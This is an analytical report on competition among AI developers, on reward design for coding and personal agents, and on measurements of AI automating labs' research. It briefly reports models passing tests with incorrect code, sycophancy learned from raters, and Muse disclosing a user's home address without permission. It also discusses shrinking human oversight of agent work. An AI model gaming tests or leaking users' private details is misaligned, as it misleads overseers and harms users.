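The best-known evidence that Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI comes from Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and expense software. Axios reported that in March 2026 Anthropic was taking more than 73% of spending by Ramp customers buying AI tools for the first time. Ten weeks earlier the two companies had split this spending evenly, and in early December OpenAI had led by 60 to 40. In April, Anthropic also passed OpenAI in number of business customers on Ramp.

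This is a narrow sample. A company that has used ChatGPT for two years does not appear among first-time buyers, however much it spends. Businesses that choose Ramp may also be younger and more technical than most. The earlier figures divide the market between OpenAI and Anthropic, so they leave out Google, which can include AI in office software that a company already buys. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Ramp might record such a purchase as a payment to Amazon, or miss it entirely if a large company doesn't pay through Ramp.

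The lead did not keep widening either. In the third quarter, OpenAI's business revenue doubled, while Anthropic's total revenue grew 47%. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slowdown partly to models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but expected growth to pick up again. Anthropic still added more in dollars, about $5.4 billion compared with OpenAI's $2.5 billion. But this comparison overstates Anthropic's relative gain because, as 凤凰网 explains, Anthropic counts sales by its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

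### Meta

Meta released its coding agent, Muse Code, in beta on August 5, 2026, five days before Zuckerberg's essay on superintelligence for everyone and about five weeks before its personal agent, Muse. Muse Code can divide a big job among several agents working in parallel. SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026) interprets the release as an attempt to recoup some of the hundreds of billions of dollars Meta has been investing in data centers. Meta's shares had fallen the week before the release, after a weak revenue forecast and a sharp drop in free cash flow.

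Muse then went to the top of the app download charts. Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to the broadcaster CNA. If 5.6% of them paid $20 a month, matching the share of ChatGPT users who paid in February, Muse would have 560,000 subscribers and bring in about $134 million a year. That is very little compared with what Meta spends. Muse will need far more users, or some income from shopping or ads, to cover its costs.

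Meta has also moved towards business customers. On September 29, the day Dots came out, it connected Muse to tools that small businesses use. On October 12 it introduced the Muse Wonder models, which developers can build into their own software or use through Muse Code. The same family will also power the personal agent. In *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026), Wang says the models are particularly strong at "personal and professional agentic work".

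By some definitions, this is already an enterprise offering, since a business can pay Meta for access to its models and for a coding agent. But Siegler wrote at the end of September that Meta was still working on its push into larger companies, and that Muse was a consumer product until then. Connections to small-business tools are very different from the multimillion-dollar contracts Anthropic sells, but they fit quite well with Zuckerberg's stated aim of serving individuals and small firms. Muse Code fits that aim less well, since large software projects mostly belong to large organizations.

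### Google

Google gives its assistant away more freely than the other developers do because it can afford to. Its advertising brought in more than $260 billion in 2024, so its main purpose for the assistant is to keep people from taking their searches elsewhere. According to Cohen and colleagues, the Gemini app had more than 60 million daily users on phones in December 2025 and earned about 60 cents a year from each, compared with about $9 for ChatGPT. The image generator Nano Banana, released in August 2025, raised downloads of the app by 373%. PPC Land reported that, according to Alphabet, the app had passed 1 billion monthly users by October 2026.

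These figures cover only phones, so they exclude Gemini in Google's search engine, browser and office software, as well as what businesses pay for Google's models. Google also released coding tools in 2025, including Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

Google also earns money from Anthropic's customers. It owns part of Anthropic, resells Claude through Google's cloud marketplace and supplies much of Anthropic's computing power. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments at about $115 billion with Google Cloud, plus about $161 billion in leases, arranged through the chipmaker Broadcom, for systems that use Google's chips. Google can therefore profit if coding agents succeed commercially, even if its own do not.

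### Specialists, or one agent sold in two ways?

Cohen and colleagues argue that the companies are specializing. They say OpenAI pursues scale with ChatGPT, Google uses Gemini to protect its other businesses, and Anthropic charges a small group of professionals high prices for Claude. They examined 15 model launches and found that the total number of users grew around every one. For example, ChatGPT's audience grew after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is consistent with the products serving different needs, although a fast-growing market can also hide a lot of competition. They caution that they found only a correlation. Their data stop in December 2025, before Muse and Dots existed and before OpenAI turned towards business.

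Alternatively, each developer may be building one general agent and selling it in two ways. Programming is such a general skill that a coding agent is useful well beyond software engineering, as Willison points out. A developer with a good coding agent can therefore add a friendlier interface and sell it to new people. Anthropic did this with Cowork. OpenAI gave its personal agent access to Codex, and Meta started with a coding agent and began selling a personal one a month later.

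The products have mostly moved from consumer use towards work. OpenAI went from consumers towards companies, and Meta added programmers and small businesses to its audience within weeks. Anthropic has not made a comparable effort to reach families. If the developers are converging, it is on paid work, probably mainly because a programmer who pays by usage brings in 50 times as much revenue as an ordinary subscriber.

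Only OpenAI's revenue supports the view that the two strategies are converging, with half coming from consumers and half from businesses. Anthropic's customers are still overwhelmingly organizations. Meta and Google still get most of their revenue from advertisers, and a new coding agent doesn't change that. The companies' products therefore seem to be converging faster than their sources of revenue.

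Revenue by product over the next year or so could help settle the matter. If Muse Code and Meta's sales to developers grew to rival what Muse earns, or if individuals came to supply a third of Anthropic's revenue, specialization would look temporary. It would also help if OpenAI and Meta published how many people use the same agent at work and at home, as both companies hope people will. If most dots are used only to write software and most Muse agents only for personal tasks such as planning dinners, the two products serve separate markets even if their features match.

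Developers also reveal their priorities when computing power runs short, because they have to choose between customers. OpenAI dropped its video app and put more resources into Codex. When Anthropic rented extra capacity from SpaceX in May 2026, it said the deal would let it raise usage limits for Claude Code and for developers. Both choices favored paid work. Meta's stated aim implies that it would slow down Muse Code to keep a free agent running for millions of families, but nobody outside the company knows yet whether it would.

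How developers earn money may be the most lasting difference. A developer that charges by the token earns more when its agent does more work, while one that relies on ads or commissions earns more when people view ads or buy things, even if the software is identical. If there is only one product, these revenue models should become more alike as heavy users of personal agents start paying for the computation they use. Zuckerberg's proposed auction for extra computing power would move in that direction, as did OpenAI's tighter limits on its $200 plan.

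## Do the two kinds of product need different models?

A developer can sell one agent to both families and programmers only if a single model does both jobs well. Meta says it trains its models specifically to be personal agents, while OpenAI launched Dots on its existing general model. The two jobs differ most clearly in reinforcement learning, because the developer has to decide what to reward.

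### When a machine can check the work

Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of $100 or more, but its program still charges for shipping on an order of exactly $100. The developer gives the model a copy of the program and 20 automatic tests, one of which fails because of this mistake. The model reads the code and proposes a change, and then the tests run. The attempt scores 1 if all 20 tests pass and 0 otherwise.

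In one common method, the model tries the same task several times and the training algorithm compares the attempts. If two out of eight pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to these differences, making the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need a constant supply of tasks that the current model can solve only some of the time.

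This kind of reward is consistent, since running the tests again normally gives the same result, and nobody has to read the code. But the tests cover only what their writers thought of, so a model can learn to pass them with incorrect code. On a long project, a single score at the end also doesn't show which of several thousand steps helped. According to *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's announcement of its October model family, the company trained these models on "diverse, long-running tasks" to help them keep making progress through repeated rounds of testing and revision.

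People still have to supply the tasks. Li (2026) reports in *Meta turns its engineers into trainers in coding race* that in August 2026 Meta was using its own engineers as trainers to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to 박 (2026) in *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시*, subscribers to Meta's coding agent Muse Code also let the company train future models on their code and conversations by default, in return for higher usage limits, though they can turn this off.

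### When only the user can judge

For a week of family dinners, the developer might start by showing people two plans, one with simple dishes and one with ambitious ones, and asking which they prefer. It then trains a second network, called a reward model, to give each plan a score that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers plan A to plan B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. If 70% of people prefer the simple plan, its score should be about 0.85 higher. The reward model can then score new plans that nobody has rated, and reinforcement learning proceeds much as it does for code.

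This signal is very noisy. If 60% of all parents would prefer the simple plan and the developer asks five of them, there is about a 32% chance that most of the five will choose the other plan. Asking more people reduces this error, but it costs money and doesn't help if raters consistently favor the wrong thing. For example, raters who favor flattery are one source of sycophancy.

Raters also judge a plan before anyone has tried it. Zuckerberg's agent chooses baking projects for him and his daughter. In a September 2026 interview, published in Chinese as 华尔街见闻's transcript *扎克伯格谈Muse*, he said he learned that cake pops were a bad choice for beginners only after they had made them. He now tells the agent which steps were too hard, and it adjusts the next project.

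A developer can make errands easier to check by simulating them. For example, a second model plays a parent ordering food, who has $120 to spend, a child with a nut allergy and a free evening on Thursday. When the conversation ends, a program uses the simulated shop's records to check the total, the ingredients, the delivery day and whether the agent asked before paying. An agent that got everything right except the day might score 0.75, while one that paid without asking might score 0 whatever else it did. This reward is nearly as consistent as a software test, but it doesn't measure whether a real family would have enjoyed the food.

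Continued use is the closest measure of what the developer wants, but it is the slowest signal, taking weeks to collect. People also stay out of habit or leave because of the price.

Wang's team at Meta turned some of this into a checklist of more than 100 behaviors and abilities that Muse should have. Each had a minimum level for release and a higher level that counted as good, according to 龙 in *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*. The team checked every new version against the list, and Wang said that a version with 80 green items and 20 red ones wasn't good enough. 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026) reports that the team tested and trained the items one at a time.

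The two kinds of reward therefore differ in degree. With enough work, a developer can turn "be helpful" into a hundred narrower tests. But someone has to choose those tests, and Wang says the product's point of view came mainly from one colleague, Nat Friedman. A team that trains a model to fix shipping charges depends much less on one person's taste.

### The case for a specialized model

In *Muse Wonder*, an October 2026 episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, Zuckerberg said that Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents". He argued that personal agents need a particular mix of skills. In September, he had told the interviewer that a developer can't get this mix by training an existing model a little more, and that it has to include suitable data from pretraining onwards.

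One of these skills is understanding images and video. Zuckerberg said this is disproportionately important for what people do with Meta's services, and that Wang had focused on it from the start. Zuckerberg's favorite example is his martial arts training, where cameras in his gym film him and Muse comments on his balance and hip position between rounds. A programmer working with text files has little use for this ability.

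Personal assistants also need memory. Meta uses the name Active Memory for carrying important facts about a user between conversations and retrieving them when they matter. Wang told Fried that the purpose is "that nobody is re-explaining themselves every time". A coding agent needs memory too, but it can look up much of what it needs in the code itself, whereas a family's preferences usually aren't written down anywhere.

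One skill on Zuckerberg's list is discretion. Suppose a pregnant user asks Muse to book a restaurant. Muse could look for one with good non-alcoholic cocktails, but it doesn't need to tell the restaurant why. It also shouldn't ask the user about every detail. According to 龙's *扎克伯格谈Muse*, Zuckerberg calls this basic social skill or common sense and says companies that train only coding agents often leave it out. A model seems unlikely to learn it from software tests.

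Specialized training hasn't made Muse reliably discreet, though. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Muse once gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited the stranger over. One incident among millions of users doesn't refute Zuckerberg's argument, but it means that adding the right data to training is not enough.

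Cost may be a stronger reason to specialize. Meta charges developers $4 for every million tokens that Muse Wonder reads and $20 for every million it writes. For its smaller model, Muse Spark 1.3, the same amounts cost $1.25 and $4.25. According to 박, Meta recommends Wonder for large programming jobs and agents that run for hours, and Spark for high volumes or when speed matters.

Muse's free plan started with an allowance of 100 million tokens a week. Suppose a family uses 1% of that, with the agent reading 900,000 tokens and writing 100,000. At list prices, Spark would cost $1.55 a week and Wonder $5.60. For a billion families, that comes to about $81 billion a year for Spark and $291 billion for Wonder. These totals are too high, because Meta's own costs are lower than its list prices and it can save money on text that a model has already read. But a model that costs three or four times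 as much to run is still a serious problem for a company that wants to give it away, while an employer can easily pay $5.60 for a task that saves a programmer an afternoon.

Speed matters for a similar reason. Zuckerberg complained that Muse once took 30 seconds to comment on a round when he had only a 60-second break. Nobody minds if a coding agent working overnight takes an extra half minute on every step. In July 2026, Zuckerberg described Meta's focus as "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost", according to Fortune (2026). A multimodal model works with images, video or sound as well as text.

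### The case for one general model

OpenAI didn't train a new model for Dots. They run on GPT-6 Astra and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot. When a dot does background research that its user hasn't asked for, OpenAI gives it only tools that read information, so it can't send messages or change anything. A developer can therefore build some of the restraint a personal agent needs into the surrounding program rather than the model.

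Zuckerberg's use of Muse as a martial arts coach also supports the case for a general model. To comment on a round, Muse has to pick out still images from the video and process them quickly, so it writes a program to do this. Zuckerberg never sees the code and just tells Muse to go faster. He expects everyone will soon be "writing tons of code" without knowing it.

Before Muse worked, he had already tried the same thing with OpenClaw, a personal agent that became popular in early 2026. According to 龙, he and his colleagues built their first version of a personal agent at home from open-source tools. It was hard to set up and unreliable, but it convinced them that billions of people would want such an agent. So the idea worked well enough to impress Meta's leaders before Meta had a model specially trained for it.

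Meta's releases also suggest that much of the specialization happens late in training. Meta released Muse Code with Muse Spark 1.2, a version specialized for programming. In early September, it released Spark 1.3, which it had trained for longer agent tasks. Wang said many of the model's usability improvements would help personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). A specially trained version of Spark 1.3 was the first model to pass every item on the Muse team's checklist. The Spark models therefore served programmers first and then families. Meta evidently didn't need a separate line of models for each product, though Zuckerberg may be right that pretraining data matters.

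A developer that shares the expensive early stages of training between two products has to complete them only once. Wang says it takes many months to train a frontier model from start to finish, including building the systems and preparing the data.

### Does skill at one kind of task carry over to the other?

Sharing works best if training on one kind of task also helps with others. In its Wonder announcement, Meta compares Spark 1.3 with its strongest model, Muse Wonder Full, on two groups of tasks, one that it focused on in the later stages of training and one that it did not target. Meta ran each model several times, varying how much computation it could use to reason before answering. Both models improved on the untargeted tasks as they reasoned for longer. But when the two models did equally well on the targeted tasks, Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones.

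Meta's explanation is that Wonder Full started from a larger and stronger pretrained model, which made its later training carry over better. It says this matters especially for personal agents, because nobody can anticipate every combination of users' goals and tools. If Meta is right, larger-scale pretraining helps both strategies, and a developer that wants a flexible assistant has a reason to build a big general model.

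This comparison doesn't show whether practice at programming makes a model better at errands. Meta chose which tasks belonged in each group, and the two models may differ in more than size. A better experiment would start with two copies of one pretrained model, train one only on software and the other only on errands, and test both on both kinds of task. The software copy would probably gain some persistence and skill at recovering from errors, since an agent needs these whether a program or a shop's website crashes, but it is very unlikely to learn which facts about a pregnancy to keep private.

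Meta treats programming as a combination of more general abilities. To build software, a model has to keep track of requirements, which takes memory, and keep working through obstacles, which Meta calls Active Focus. An agent that organizes a wedding needs both abilities too. This overlap is a good reason to expect some transfer, though Meta also has an interest in presenting its coding model as a step towards its personal one.

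### How Muse compares with its rivals

A model can be excellent at one kind of personal help but weaker at software. At its release in April 2026, Meta's first Muse Spark scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a test of health questions, and beat every rival. Meta admitted at the time that it was behind in programming and long agent tasks, according to Fortune (2026). In July, Spark 1.1 still trailed the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on one coding leaderboard.

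By October, the gap had largely closed. Meta published a table of 14 results for its two Wonder models and three rivals: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Nine results covered personal and workplace agents, four covered programming and one was an overall index. The Wonder models came first in seven and Opus 5.5 in six, according to 박.

The table below combines three of these comparisons. The programming scores come from Le Fil IA's summary, *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026), and the memory scores from The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026). Both are AI-written. The scores on the overall index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles, come from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

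| Test | Best Muse model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (long programming tasks) | 79.0 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| MemoryBench (Meta's own memory test) | 85.6 | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| Artificial Analysis index (overall ability) | 56 | 58 | 53 |

Some of Meta's largest advantages were on long programming tasks, which is odd because its head of AI had argued that the company should focus on "personal" AI rather than coding. The lead was not consistent. On ProgramBench, another programming test, the basic version of Muse Wonder scored 50.0, compared with 70.5 for Opus 5.5. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, Meta reported 57.5 for Wonder Full, but the official leaderboard listed it at 53.1, less than two points ahead of Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5.

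The memory result needs even more caution, because Meta designed and ran the test. The Stochastic Parrot gave its own 24 memory questions to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two other models, and all four answered every question correctly. It couldn't test Muse Wonder. Simple recall evidently no longer separates the best models, so an advantage would have to come from harder cases, such as noticing that something a user said a month ago matters today.

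Opus 5.5 also did well on the work that Meta specializes in. Its six wins included the overall index, and a Muse model won at least one of the four programming tests, so Opus must have won at least two of the nine tests for personal and workplace agents. Anthropic built a model that competes with Meta's on tests that Meta chose, even though it wasn't targeting families. However, these tests include legal and financial work, so they don't show which model a family would prefer to use at home.

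### How far can a developer pursue only one aim?

A developer that starts with AI for software work already has much of what a personal agent needs, including planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes. It still has to add discretion, good vision and a model cheap enough for the public. OpenAI launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that these additions don't require a new frontier model, at least for paying customers.

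A developer that starts with personal assistants is less able to ignore software, because its agent has to write programs to do its job. Wang joined Meta arguing that it should build something other than coding agents. Just over a year later, Meta was selling a coding agent and had trained a model that beat its rivals on a major programming test. Meta surely did this partly for revenue.

However, a personal agent doesn't need the best model for programming. Muse attracted its first millions of users with a version of Spark, before Wonder existed. Meta plans to offer Wonder to Muse's subscribers first and later use it to develop specialized models for everyone. Developers often make such models by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. A developer that does this still has to build the general model first.

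A company could stop improving its model once it programs well enough to run errands. That model would be of limited use for automating AI research, where it would have to choose experiments and judge unclear results over weeks. The company would also give up a stronger model that it could use to make better assistants and to help its own staff, and it would fall behind rivals that kept going. The first reason Zuckerberg gave on the podcast for building these models was that superintelligence would help Meta run the company better.

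## How much research and software work does AI now do?

AI now writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its main codebase, but Anthropic's models are probably improving only about twice as fast as they did before late 2025. Writing code is one part of AI research, and other parts have sped up much less.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published detailed figures on how much of their own research and software work AI does. They used different measures, so their figures can't be compared directly. Several of the figures are less dramatic than they sound, but their rapid growth is harder to dismiss.

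### Six levels of automation

AI research and development (R&D) consists of many jobs, and a model can be excellent at one and poor at another. Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, proposes tracking these jobs separately. OpenAI, which uses Epoch's list of tasks, describes six phases of the work: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analyzing the results, and communicating them.

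Epoch also has a scale of automation levels, from AL0 to AL5, for how far AI has taken over each task. It works much like the levels for self-driving cars. The table applies it to a made-up case in which an engineer must find out why a training run keeps crashing. AL1 and AL2, the two lighter forms of help, share a row.

| Level | Who does what | The crashing training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0 | People do everything | The engineer reads the logs and tests possible causes |
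| AL1–AL2 | AI helps with parts of the task | A model explains an error message or writes a short script |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close direction, and people make the decisions and combine the pieces | The engineer picks three likely causes and has an agent test each one |
| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of the task from a broad request, and people supervise, correct and approve | The engineer asks an agent to find the cause, then approves its fix |
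| AL5 | AI works with full autonomy | An agent notices the crash, fixes it and restarts the run |

An engineer can direct many more agents at AL4 than at AL3. At AL3 she has to decide something every few minutes, while at AL4 she can start a task and come back for the result. Anthropic describes a real case close to AL4. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

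### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies Epoch's scale to the company's own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned its automation level.

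In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was fully autonomous. So for roughly two thirds of the work, agents did large chunks while people directed them closely.

Claude rated its own contribution, which is a weakness. The list of tasks also comes from written records, so it probably misses decisions that people made in conversation or in their heads. AI is least likely to have taken over those decisions, so the true share may be lower than 26%.

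An average can also hide the most important cases. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out that AI could already lead every task in one line of research while people stay involved in most others. They want developers to report any such line separately.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Six months is a short period to extrapolate from, though. A single better model can move many similar tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once, and the remaining tasks are likely to be harder.

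Claude's share of Anthropic's code was in the low single digits, in percent, before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. It passed 80% by May 2026 and 90% by November. Anthropic calculates this as the share of lines merged by programmers into its codebase that it can trace to Claude. Other programs write some of the remaining lines, so people type even less of the code than the remaining share.

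But the figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do. If an engineer spends a week working out what to build and then has Claude write it in an hour, AI has written all of the code even though the engineer did nearly all of the work.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat smaller.

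Such polls may be unreliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR's research has also found that programmers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

Anthropic also reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. The number indicates how much Anthropic uses its own models but not what the agents achieve, since ten agents may be testing versions of an idea that a good researcher would have rejected. Some of the agents may also be idle. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If the 30,000 include waiting sessions, perhaps 6,000 are working at any moment.

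### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than the people in its research organization worked. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person there worked. By November the ratio had reached 5.7, according to OpenAI figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite.

Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that an agent running around the clock completes three workdays in a day, so the August figure does not necessarily mean three extra researchers for every human one. A ratio of 5.7 is equivalent to about two agents per employee running day and night. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain the computers. It also leaves out some usage, because its tools change too quickly to track all of it.

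Spending gives a better idea of how heavily people rely on these agents. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Two days at the median rate cost about as much as Willison's use of Claude Code for a month, also at list prices.

OpenAI says, based on its own measurements, that it has met its September 2026 goal of building an automated research intern. The claim is believable because an intern only has to complete clearly specified tasks under human direction, including some that take several days. Between January and July, agents' success rates rose on tasks of several lengths, and researchers asked for help less often. One team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

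OpenAI does have an AI intern, but one that still needs a lot of direction. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Tasks that would take a person a few days presumably need more help. OpenAI also wrote the definition and graded the test itself, using an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded.

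OpenAI's records also show that people have kept high-level planning. OpenAI sorted the text that its coding agents produce into Epoch's categories. Every category grew between January and August, including research code, which was already the largest in January. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew notably, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text. This fits Anthropic's finding that Claude fully controls none of the company's research work.

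Meta and Google are harder to assess. Pistillo and colleagues cite usage figures of this kind only from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they complain that developers choose whether and how to disclose such information. Without a figure like Anthropic's 26%, outsiders can't tell whether Meta automates less of its research than its rivals do, which leaves a large gap in any comparison of the two strategies.

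### Is AI research getting faster?

Agents can do a lot of work without speeding up progress. METR tried to measure progress itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

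They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Models could be improving more slowly at work that is harder to define and test, such as choosing a good research question.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

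METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is very unsure about this share. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and other changes, such as more computing power or staff, would account for the rest. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Readers can't check the whole argument. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

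Some of the evidence comes from models that the public can't use. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who test only released models may therefore notice the acceleration late. Models are also nearing the limits of the tests. METR times how long tasks take a person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. Anthropic notes that this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

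Anthropic's public estimate was more cautious. In an August document, it said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. This small difference matters because Anthropic tied one of its safety thresholds to the pace of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

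### Why automating 90% of the work doesn't make it ten times faster

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains how AI can do so much of the work while progress only doubles. If AI speeds up a share p of a project by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI does 90 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 9, but people still need 10 hours for the rest. The project now takes 19 hours, so it is about 5.3 times faster, and human work takes up more than half of the new total. If AI instead speeds up 99 of the original hours by the same factor, they shrink to 9.9, one hour of human work remains, and the project is about 9.2 times faster.

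| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

As AI gets faster, the remaining human work takes up a larger share of a project's time. That work is as useful as before, but handing it to AI saves proportionally more time. Suppose a project would take people 100 hours, and AI does all but ten hours of that work. If AI works twice as fast as people, the project takes 55 hours. Handing over nine of the last ten human hours cuts that to 50.5, a saving of 8%, which a developer might easily give up to keep people in charge. The same change saves 43% when AI is ten times faster than people and 82% when it is 100 times faster.

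Anthropic's programmers already produce so much code with Claude that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. The company now uses a Claude model to review every proposed change, and estimates that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. People look at very little of what agents do. A developer that removes the human steps in its work before its rivals do may gain a lasting lead.

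The formula also helps explain an argument over Anthropic's poll. If AI made researchers four times as productive, overall progress would double only if that gain applied to two thirds of the process. Anthropic had argued that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough, and cites another model that would put the figure around eight.

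In Amdahl's formula, a modest change in p, the share of the process limited by researchers' labor, greatly changes how much faster they must work to double the pace. They must work five times faster if p is about 63%, but 40 times faster if it is only 51%. Nobody knows p to within 12 percentage points, so forecasts based on it can differ widely. METR's later estimate fits Redwood's guess better, since the pace seems to have roughly doubled without anyone reporting fortyfold gains.

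### What might still hold AI research back

The need for human judgment is one possible limit on how much research AI can do. Anthropic examined 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

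But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A model with this record could be very useful as a second opinion, but a lab that let it decide everything would lose many good human decisions.

When research has a clear goal and a way to measure progress, people may have little left to contribute to the experiments themselves. In one safety research project, two people spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. But the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, and deciding whether that mattered was a separate task from raising the score.

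Computing power is the other main limit, because agents can propose experiments much faster than chips can run them. Suppose the 100-hour project consists of 60 hours of coding and analysis, 10 hours of human decisions and 30 hours of waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 46 hours, which is about 2.2 times faster overall. If AI also takes over the decisions and makes them ten times faster, the project takes 37 hours. Even if AI did all of this work instantly, the project would still take 30 hours because of the experiment.

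Researchers at the leading labs think computing power is a serious limit. Pistillo and colleagues quote an estimate that a lab that employed all of the world's most brilliant people but had a hundredth of the computing power of today's labs would probably make less progress than they do. OpenAI's figures also suggest that computing power matters. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company can't credit its agents with the whole increase because it also had far more computing power than in 2025.

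But AI can loosen this limit by reducing the computing power that experiments need. In Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small AI system, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they don't show how much faster real training would become. Even a modest speed-up in real training, though, would let a developer run more experiments on the same chips, including experiments to find further speed-ups.

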